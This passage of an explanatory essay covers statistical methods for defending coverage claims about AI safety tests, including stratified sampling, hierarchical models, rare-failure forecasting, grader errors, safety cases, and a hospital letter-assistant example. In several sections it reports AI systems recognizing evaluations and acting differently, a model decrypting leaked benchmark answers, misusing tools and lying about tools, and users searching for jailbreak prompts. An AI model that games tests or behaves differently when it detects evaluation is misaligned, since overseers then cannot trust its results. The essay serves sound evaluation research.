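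On one benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that proportional allocation had 91.4% of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, their method had 83.7%, and Neyman allocation with the true $\sigma_i$ had 82.8%. Even knowing the $\sigma_i$ exactly would therefore have removed less than a fifth of the error with these strata. At one sample size, their method appeared to beat the theoretical optimum by five points, so differences of that size may be noise.

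They also added a constant to the estimated $\sigma_i$, so that a stratum on which the small model always agreed with itself would still get at least 60% as many labels per question as the most uncertain one. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) illustrates why this minimum is useful. It used an automatic judge's scores to allocate human labels when evaluating 19 systems. The error fell for 13 of them, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one case, the judge gave nearly perfect scores to a stratum where human verdicts still varied, and the rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five.

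These savings apply to estimates of an average and don't reduce the number of tests needed to bound each of 100 cells separately.

### When the weights are wrong

The standard error doesn't account for errors in the weights. In the three-stratum example, suppose very hard requests actually make up 10% of use instead of the 5% the tester assumed, and routine requests make up 65% instead of 70%. The true overall failure rate is then 8.15%, but the tester's estimate still centers on 5.7%. This error of 2.45 percentage points is more than four times the Neyman standard error, and running more tests wouldn't reduce it.

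A tester can calculate the largest possible error in advance. If the weights put at most a share $d$ of use in the wrong strata, the error is at most $d$ times the difference between the highest and lowest stratum failure rates. Here that is $0.05 \times (50\%-1\%)$, or 2.45 points.

Wrong weights also weaken the claim based on 299 clean tests. If no cell is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most $r$ times the rate on the test distribution. With $r = 2$, the 1% bound becomes 2%. If the tests leave out a kind of request that occurs in use, no finite $r$ exists.

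### Borrowing strength from other cells

Few testers can run 299 tests in each of 100 cells. A *hierarchical model* is meant to work with fewer. It treats the cells' failure rates as draws from one shared distribution, which it estimates from all the results together. Each cell's estimate combines the cell's own results with that distribution. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, and say that cells with few tests "borrow strength" from the others.

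For example, suppose the other cells suggest that failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49, which has a mean of 2%. After $f$ failures in $n$ tests, the estimate for a new cell is

$$\frac{1+f}{50+n}$$

The other cells therefore count the same as 50 extra tests, one of which failed. After three clean tests in the cell, the estimated failure rate is 1.9%, and if the assumed distribution is right, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 5.6%. The three clean tests alone would give an upper bound of 63%. But the hierarchical model gives a bound of 5.9% before any tests in the cell, so nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that this cell resembles the others.

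That assumption can hide a bad cell. If the system fails half the time there, it passes all three tests one time in eight, and the estimate is again 1.9%. After 10 failures in 20 tests the estimate is only 15.7%, and after 150 failures in 300 it is 43%. Pooling works well if the tester has no reason, before seeing results, to expect one cell to differ from another, and if the shared distribution has the right shape. A distribution that makes extreme cells very unlikely will pull the estimate for an extreme cell towards the average.

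A hierarchical model can also pool results across the grid by giving each regime and each tier its own effect and adding the two, which takes 24 free parameters instead of 100. It can then predict the failure rate for hard medical questions in Spanish from results on easier medical questions in Spanish and on hard questions in other regimes. If the system has a problem only with hard questions in that regime, the prediction will miss it. Adding a separate term for every cell allows for such problems, but pooling also shrinks those terms toward zero when data are sparse.

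*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents hierarchical modelling software from the UK AI Security Institute, intended for evaluations with fewer than 20 results as well as large ones. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all the items is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is roughly 66%, midway between the two domains' accuracies. Luettgau and colleagues consider this more intuitive, but neither average is the success rate users would see in practice. Someone who sends coding requests 90% of the time would see about 51%.

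The settings for this example also assume that domains typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, roughly the difference between 50% and 52.5%. The two domains differ by about 1.8. Each has over 1,000 items, enough for the data to outweigh the assumption. With only a handful of items in each, the same settings would pull the two estimates close together.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with the *cluster bootstrap*, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since pooling towards a wrong average would also make estimates stable.

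NIST, the US standards institute, has tried similar methods. Its *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, describes fitting *generalized linear mixed models*, which give each question its own difficulty, to 22 leading language models' results on three benchmarks. Estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The method requires more assumptions, some of which can be tested against the data. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the fitted difficulties were only weakly related to the levels that the question writers had assigned, so a tester would gain little by pooling results within those levels.

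Hierarchical models are a sensible way to estimate many failure rates from limited data and to decide which cells need more tests. But they provide much weaker evidence that no cell is dangerous than tests in the cells themselves do. A tester who uses them should at least publish each cell's raw counts next to its pooled estimate.

### Templates and repeated runs

All of the totals above count independent tests. Suppose a tester writes 100 templates and makes ten items from each by changing names and numbers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template and $m$ is the number of items per template, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor of

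$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.3$ the factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 items give about as much information as 270 independent ones. For a run with no failures, the cautious choice is to count templates instead of items, just as the 90 chemical-hazard runs counted as nine tests. Each of the 100 cells would then need 757 templates.

Ignoring such groups also produces false discoveries. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) studied when language models abandon correct medical answers under pressure from a user. The models consistently gave in more often on some questions than on others. By treating every answer as independent, an ordinary regression would have understated the standard errors and found too many effects, so the analysis gave each question its own term.

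Running the same question several times creates groups too. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise between runs of one task from the differences between tasks. If $B$ is the variance between questions' failure rates and $W$ is the average variance between runs of one question, then testing $J$ questions $r$ times each gives

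$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{B}{J}+\frac{W}{Jr}$$

For example, the failure rate might be 20%, with $B = 0.12$ and $W = 0.04$. If the claim concerns only the questions in the benchmark, the first term disappears.

| Tests | Standard error for all such questions | Standard error for these questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 questions, ten times each | 3.5 | 0.6 |
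| 1,000 questions, once each | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Repeats are therefore useful for measuring performance on a fixed benchmark but a poor way to learn about new questions. The relative value of repeats and new questions depends on the task. In an example from NIST, models averaged about 83% on both a set of table-reading questions and a set on spotting logical fallacies. Results on a given table question were more consistent, while differences between table questions were larger, so adding new questions helps relatively more for table reading. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, Luettgau and colleagues found that AI models got the same result on every attempt at most tasks, so nine of the ten repeats of those tasks added almost no information.

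### Cells chosen after the results

Results for a stratum are equally unreliable whether a tester picked it because it looked safe or because it looked weak. If each of ten attributes can be fixed at one of four values or left free, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible strata.

A Bonferroni correction for all the candidate strata requires fewer extra tests than might be expected. With the correction, a stratum chosen after seeing the results needs 1,900 clean tests to support a 1% bound, compared with 299 for one chosen in advance. But drawing 299 new tests from the chosen stratum takes less work.

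*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its main comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, and labels its other comparisons exploratory. This standard is reasonable for listing possible weaknesses but too lenient for approving cells, because at a 5% limit a tester who approved 100 cells would have to accept that about five might not meet the bound.

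### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

No way of dividing tests among strata makes it practical to observe failures that occur once in a million uses. Jones and colleagues try to forecast these failures by measuring more than whether each test passed. A query that gets a safe answer in one test might still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. They measure this chance, called the query's *elicitation probability*, for every query in a small sample and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

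The extrapolation assumes that, far enough into the tail, $-\ln(-\ln p)$ rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least one in 10,000. Between these points, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

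They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. Underestimates give a developer false reassurance. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal curve.

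Running 900 tests without a failure would only have bounded the failure rate below 0.33%, so the forecasts are much more informative. But they are not bounds and have no confidence level. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's output probabilities. Measuring it by repeated sampling takes much more computation. At 100 samples per query, 900 queries take 90,000 runs, as many as trying all 90,000 queries once.

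They checked forecasts over a range of up to about a thousandfold, far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. They also drew the small and large samples from the same distribution, whereas attackers change their queries in response to what works. Even without an attacker, the forecast could fail if a rare stratum's queries are much riskier than the rest but none of them is in the sample. The ten highest probabilities would then all come from other strata, and the forecast would extrapolate the wrong tail.

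## Whether a coverage claim for a general-purpose model can be defended

A bound from 299 clean tests applies to inputs like the ones the tester drew, but a developer who calls a language model safe to release makes a claim about the inputs millions of people will send it after release. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

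To get from test results to a failure rate in use, the developer needs six premises:

1. The strata include every kind of input the claim is about.
2. The tester has put each input in the right stratum.
3. The tests in each stratum represent what users send there.
4. The oracle is right.
5. The model behaves in use as it does in tests.
6. The users' inputs, the model and its tools stay as they were.

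If all six premises are true and the tests bound the failure rate below 1% in every stratum, the failure rate in use is below 1%, with the same confidence as the test results. The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise.

Some false premises do limited damage. Suppose the bound in every stratum is $b$, but a share $u$ of use falls outside the strata. Even if the model always fails there, the overall failure rate is at most

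$$(1-u)\,b + u$$

With $b = 1\%$ and $u = 2\%$, the bound is 2.98%. Other false premises remove the bound. For example, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could have any failure rate in use.

### Inputs that nobody listed

Nobody can list everything people might ask a chatbot, and long conversations make the problem much worse. If there were only 1,000 kinds of message, a ten-message conversation could follow any of $10^{30}$ sequences. The model's answer can depend on the whole sequence. As Ma and colleagues point out, it can also depend on the state of the system and on outside information.

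Agents also partly choose their own inputs. An agent that opens the wrong file reads different text from one that opens the right file, so its later inputs depend on the model under test. A log of what the previous model encountered is therefore an imperfect sample of what the new one will encounter.

The best way to defend a coverage claim is to sample from real use, because kinds of input that nobody listed then appear as often as they do in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI can do this before a new model has any users. The team takes a conversation that a user had with a recent model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader looks for known kinds of misbehavior, and a separate audit looks for new ones. The tester no longer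 needs a complete list of the kinds of input, but does need enough conversations and an audit that notices problems.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. For banned content whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The team also forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. Overall, the replays were about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most.

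The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Outside testers can't see a company's private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had made public in 2023 and 2024. The predicted failure rates were typically within about a factor of three of the real ones. But for six agent-related kinds of failure, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two-thirds of the public conversations had at most two user messages, so they contained little that resembled an agent's work.

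Sorting errors matter less for an overall failure rate, which a random sample gives without any strata. They do matter for a claim about each stratum, because a faulty classifier can move the hardest medical prompts into another group. A narrower claim may not need a classifier if, for example, a hospital's booking system already records which clinic a patient attended.

### Users who search for failures

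Stratum weights describe what people usually send, but some users look for inputs that break the model. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets a harmful answer. Most users will never send one, but someone who tries 10,000 varied prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one and can then post it online. If copies of that prompt come to make up 0.1% of traffic and work half the time, the overall failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.06%, even though the model hasn't changed.

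Better weights don't solve this, because attackers choose what to send after seeing what works. The developer can instead make two claims. One gives a failure rate for people who use the model normally. The other describes how much effort went into attacking the model, for example that ten specialists worked for a week without finding a prompt that produced instructions for a weapon. The second claim isn't a failure rate, and it weakens as attackers invent new techniques.

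### Graders that share the model's mistakes

A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but a page of advice needs a grader to judge whether it is right. In large evaluations, the grader is usually another language model. If it misses a share $m$ of the failures, a true failure rate of $\theta$ is recorded as $(1-m)\theta$. An upper bound of $b$ on the recorded rate therefore supports only a bound of $b/(1-m)$ on the true rate. If the grader misses 30% of failures, for example, a bound of 1% becomes about 1.4%, which is tolerable as long as the tester knows $m$.

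The larger danger is that the grader and the model fail on the same inputs, which safety engineers call a *common mode failure*. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, raise it as an objection to using one AI system to check another, and warn that even different models may share limitations if they learned from the same data. Suppose the model and the grader each make mistakes on 1% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, the grader passes a wrong answer on one input in 10,000. If they make mistakes on exactly the same inputs, it passes a wrong answer on one in 100, and the tester records no failures.

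Testers can check whether a grader misses errors by planting known errors and counting how many it catches. People should also review a random sample of the answers that passed, because the errors the grader missed won't be among the recorded failures.

### Leaked answers and recognized tests

A model that saw the answers during training will do better on the test than in use. A model with web access can also find them while taking the test. The answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires models to find obscure information online, have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

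Keeping the questions private helps defend a coverage claim. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the US standards institute now grades models on data that only it provides. A tester can also use inputs that didn't exist when training ended, such as last week's customer emails.

A model can detect that it is being tested even when the questions are new. According to OpenAI, such detection has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

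Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was right or wrong. Some of the models may therefore have failed because they guessed wrongly what the testers wanted.

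This is reassuring about those six models, but it makes the premise harder to defend. If the gap can go in either direction, a developer has to measure it before treating test results as a worst case or a best case. Replayed conversations reduce the problem, since Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in replays as in real use.

A cautious tester could also discard every test the model recognized. If that removes 40% of 299 clean tests, about 180 remain, and the bound weakens from 1% to about 1.7%. This works only if the tester can tell which tests the model recognized and if the remaining tests still represent ordinary use.

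### When the model, its tools or its users change

Even a perfect set of tests describes the system only as it was on the day of testing. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software release. A language model's developer may change the model, its system prompt, a safety filter or a search tool every few weeks.

A model's answers can get worse even if the model stays the same. Ma and colleagues divide an application into ordinary code that fetches data and calls tools, a layer that assembles the prompt, and the model itself. A formatting mistake in the ordinary code can produce a faulty prompt and therefore a wrong answer. Developers can at least test that code by conventional methods.

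OpenAI's forecasts provide some evidence about which changes matter most. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own traffic, which removed any difference in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors remained, because the replay software didn't reproduce the real tools and settings accurately enough. With a perfect replica, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For that release, the inaccurate replica caused larger errors than changes in the conversations did, though a few months may be too short for people's habits to change much.

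A developer can deal with change by limiting the claim to a particular version, repeating the tests after updates, and checking a sample of real outputs. Suppose people check 100 random outputs a week and raise an alarm if they find nine or more failures in four weeks. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, the alarm has about an 85% chance of going off in the next four weeks. If the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of four-week periods. Detecting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would require checking far more outputs.

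### Narrowing the claim

All six premises are easier to defend if the claim covers less. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general models have so many applications that their safety is "intractable" to evaluate without a defined operating domain. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf therefore proposes giving AI systems an operational design domain, as engineers do for automated vehicles, and assessing each intended use separately.

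Khlaaf's domain has five headings. A hospital that wants a language model to draft letters from its specialists to family doctors might fill them in as follows.

| Heading | Example for the letter assistant |
|---|---|
| Application | Outpatient letters at one hospital |
| Users and other people involved | The specialist who signs, the family doctor who reads, the patient |
| Vector (the parts of the system through which harm can arise) | Typed notes, the stored drug list, the drafting screen |
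| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, pregnancy |
| Assets | Patient records, computing equipment |

Assessors look for hazards in combinations of these entries. When they combine "pregnancy" with "stored drug list", for instance, they might notice that an outdated list could lead the assistant to recommend continuing a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. They rate each hazard by probability and severity, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment until the remaining risk is acceptable.

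This is a good way to find hazards that deserve their own stratum, but it doesn't provide stratum weights. Khlaaf leaves estimating probabilities to future work, explaining that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The headings are also human categories, so Ryan and McDermid's objection to driving domains applies too. The assistant's mistakes might depend on the layout of the notes, which isn't covered by any heading.

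McDermid and colleagues draw a related contrast between *upstream* safety work, which examines what a model can do wherever people use it, and *downstream* work, which starts with a system in its setting and identifies how it could cause harm there. A humanoid robot in a care home needs to limit its force around frail people, while in a factory the most important safeguard for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. Similarly, a model that omits one sentence in 100 is harmless when summarizing restaurant reviews but dangerous if the omitted sentence records an allergy.

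Downstream engineers often aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million operations, but in upstream tests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues explain that these figures alone don't show whether the risk is acceptable, because that depends on where people use the model.

They also doubt that anyone can analyze a component well without knowing its use. In their example, an electric car might have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle, or some other arrangement, and analyzing every arrangement is harder than analyzing the actual car. A language model has vastly more possible uses than a motor.

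### Certifying that a model stays on topic

A coverage claim limited to one domain holds only if the system stays within that domain. An automated shuttle can use a rain sensor to detect weather it wasn't approved for, but a text box accepts any input. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee that limits off-topic replies, even when a user tries to provoke them.

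Let $F$ be the set of unwanted replies, and let $M(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the system gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The system has a *domain certificate* at level $\varepsilon$ if

$$M(y\mid x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \in F$$

Their method, VALID, uses two language models. The main model, $L$, writes a reply. A smaller guide model, $G$, has learned only from text in the permitted domain, and it calculates how probable the reply is without seeing the prompt. For a reply of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the system accepts the reply only if

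$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where the deployer chooses $k$. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer.

The guarantee follows almost immediately. The system never gives a reply that fails the check, and a reply that passes has $L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the probability of giving it is therefore at most

$$T\,2^{kN}\,G(y)$$

The prompt doesn't appear in this expression, so no wording of the request can raise the limit.

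Suppose $k = 2$, $T = 1$ and the reply has 20 tokens. If the guide model gives each token a probability of 1/4, as it might for ordinary medical text, the limit is $2^{40} \times 2^{-40} = 1$, so it rules nothing out. If it gives each token a probability of 1/16, as it might for advice on tax fraud, the limit is $2^{40} \times 2^{-80}$, or about one in a trillion.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with a main model about 40 times the size of the guide. The main model alone scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. With a certificate at $10^{-5}$, the score fell to 66.7%, because the system also rejected some good answers. At $10^{-10}$ it fell to 47.7%.

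The certificate limits each unwanted reply separately, and there are many ways to word the same bad advice. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one unwanted reply a year. At that limit, any one wording would appear at most about once every three years on average, but the limits for 1,000 wordings add up to about 315 appearances a year. The team also can't list every unwanted reply, so it checks the certificate on a sample.

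The certificate also does not show that replies within the domain are right. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot might accept "Once a year" as an answer to "How often should I shower?" because the same words could answer a tax question. They concede that the guide model may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. For the letter assistant, "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are both ordinary medical text. Certification can help show that the assistant will rarely write about topics outside its domain, but the hospital still has to test whether the letters are correct.

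### Why developers still need broad evaluations

The hospital can narrow its claim because it controls how staff use the assistant, but the company that trained the underlying model has much less control over its use. Many people use general models directly, with no hospital or carmaker to define a domain. If a company publishes a model's parameters, it has little control over what others build with the model.

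Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, agree that safety depends on context, but they consider some capabilities worrying in any context, such as hiding behavior during testing and undermining human oversight. They want developers to establish with high confidence that models don't behave in these ways, and then to assess the remaining risks once the context is clear.

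Broad evaluation is also the best chance to catch a flaw before it reaches every product built on the model. If 500 hospitals use the same model and it misreads a newly approved drug name, all 500 may start making the same mistake in the same week, and each will have only a few cases in which to notice it.

These are strong reasons to test widely, but they support a search for failures more than an estimate of how often failures occur. If testers in a broad evaluation find that a model will help someone make a weapon, that one result refutes the claim that it never does. If they find nothing, the developer can report what they tried and how hard they looked. Converting this record into a failure rate would require an operational profile for everything people do with the model. McDermid and colleagues suggest a more practical use for the results. Developers could pass on the kinds of failure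 they find, and the hospital's engineers could work out what each would mean for a letter.

### Where coverage evidence fits in a safety case

A developer who wants regulators or customers to accept a claim can present it in a safety case. Habli and colleagues arrange such a case in layers. At the top, the developer argues that the distribution of benefits and risks is fair. Below that, they make an argument about the whole system, identifying hazards and deriving safety requirements from them. Further down, they have to show that the AI model meets those requirements in its defined environment.

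Coverage evidence belongs in that lower argument, where it supports the claim that the test data are good enough. Habli and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In one of their examples, a satellite that detects wildfires must identify 95% of the active fires in its images of a region. Testing it on representative images can show whether it reaches 95%, but whether missing one fire in 20 is acceptable depends on what happens when the fire service gets no alert.

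Requirements based on hazards can also reveal problems that a list of tested patient groups would miss. Habli and colleagues describe an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can cause serious harm. The system recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers added a penalty for sudden changes and retrained the system, its rate fell to 8%.

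In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for the most advanced AI models rely too heavily on tests of the finished product. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design and treat the final tests as only one part of the argument. This criticism applies to a safety case that rests mainly on test coverage.

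However, a developer can choose training data carefully and still be surprised by what the model learns, so the argument has to rely more on tests than it would for a jet engine. The letter assistant's makers can strengthen their case with design decisions whose effects they can predict, such as using ordinary code instead of the model to copy the drug list into the letter.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and that a careless organization can treat them as mere paperwork. Safety cases are still useful for a coverage claim, mainly because they require the developer to write down the premises, where a critic can find them.

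### What guidance asks and what developers publish

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to run evaluations with *external validity*, meaning that the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behavior outside the test environment. The code also calls for evaluators to test the model with tools and supporting software that match what people are expected to use with it.

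The US standards institute distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and a developer who reports generalized accuracy has to say which larger population of questions the benchmark represents. The paper *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark builders construct representative datasets, prepare for leaked questions, and justify their claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

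Guidance on agents is less settled. An international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. At the accompanying meeting, however, members still had open questions about how to evaluate agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November 2026 report on the model's tests and safeguards, shows how hard external validity is to establish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card's results from automated audits of the model's behavior. In 43% of the audit transcripts, reviewers with access to the model's internal workings judged that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. For three earlier models,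 the figure was between 32% and 36%.

According to cheema, the card provides little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Publishing the 43% figure is useful because it warns readers that the audits may not represent ordinary use. But without the size and direction of the effect, readers can't correct for it. A comparison between evaluations and real use, like the one Hsu and Arnesen made, would help.

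Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to a premise-by-premise argument. It sets out numbered claims about the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. One is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which is a claim of completeness. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that models recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. The main claims use words such as "unlikely" and "low" instead of failure rates, which is probably more honest than giving a precise number for catastrophes that nobody has observed.

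OpenAI's replays come closest to meeting the guidance on representativeness, because they start from real conversations and the team checks the forecasts after release. But the main forecasts cover only part of the company's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests that other companies' software sends directly to the model, which is probably how a hospital's letter assistant would work.

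### Two claims about a letter-writing assistant

Suppose software at the hospital fetches a specialist's notes and the patient's drug list, the language model drafts a letter, and the specialist corrects and signs it. The vendor might make this claim:

> We tested the model across 20 medical specialties and it answered 97% of questions correctly, so it is safe for clinical documentation.

The evidence supports a claim only about exam questions like the ones in the test. "Clinical documentation" includes everything from referral letters to death certificates, and "safe" could mean almost anything. To support the claim as written, the vendor would need a complete list of document types, the share of each in use, a definition of a dangerous error, and tests on real documents of every type with each hospital's software. The exam results provide none of this. The exam also doesn't test for omissions,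 which are among the most likely errors in a letter.

A defensible claim for the same model is longer and covers much less:

> In the cardiology, diabetes and orthopedic clinics at this hospital, fewer than 1% of the letters the assistant drafts from typed English notes contain a wrong or missing drug, dose or allergy. This applies to the current model, instructions and records software. We have 95% confidence that the claim is true of all three clinics. It expires after six months or when anyone changes the assistant.

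The hospital can support each premise with specific evidence.

| What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The three clinics cover all the letters in the claim | The software refuses requests from other clinics |
| Each letter is in the right stratum | The booking system records the clinic |
| The tests represent use | A random sample of recent patients, from many specialists |
| The reviewers recognize errors | Clinicians check every sampled draft, including some with planted errors |
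| The assistant behaves as it would in use | It drafts letters from live notes in the background, and nobody sends them |
| Nothing important changes | A fixed version, monthly checks and new tests after any update |

Drafting in the background is particularly helpful because the assistant receives the same input as in real use. The notes are also too recent to have been in its training data. Deliberate attacks are less likely than with a public chatbot, but specialists may paste in emails from patients, which could contain instructions to the model. The hospital should either block pasted text or test it as a separate stratum.

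Checking drafts against the record isn't always enough. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care staff who sometimes have to give a drug in an emergency before a doctor has written the prescription. If outpatient records lag in the same way, a letter could match the record and still omit a drug the patient is taking. For some of the sample, the reviewers should therefore also check with the specialist or the patient.

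The number of drafts required depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 90% of the planted errors, so that a true error rate of 1% shows up as 0.9%. Dividing the 5% risk among three clinics leaves about 1.7% for each, and the zero-failure formula then requires 453 drafts per clinic with no recorded error. An assistant that makes an error in one draft in 1,000 would pass in all three clinics only about 29% of the time.

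The hospital should therefore plan for a few errors. If it allows up to two recorded errors in each clinic, it needs about 860 drafts per clinic, or 2,580 in all. The same assistant would then pass about 87% of the time. Reviewing the drafts at five minutes each would take about 215 hours.

These tests measure the drafts before the specialist corrects them. The hospital would need a separate study to find out how many errors remain in the signed letters, since specialists who have read hundreds of good drafts may stop checking the doses.
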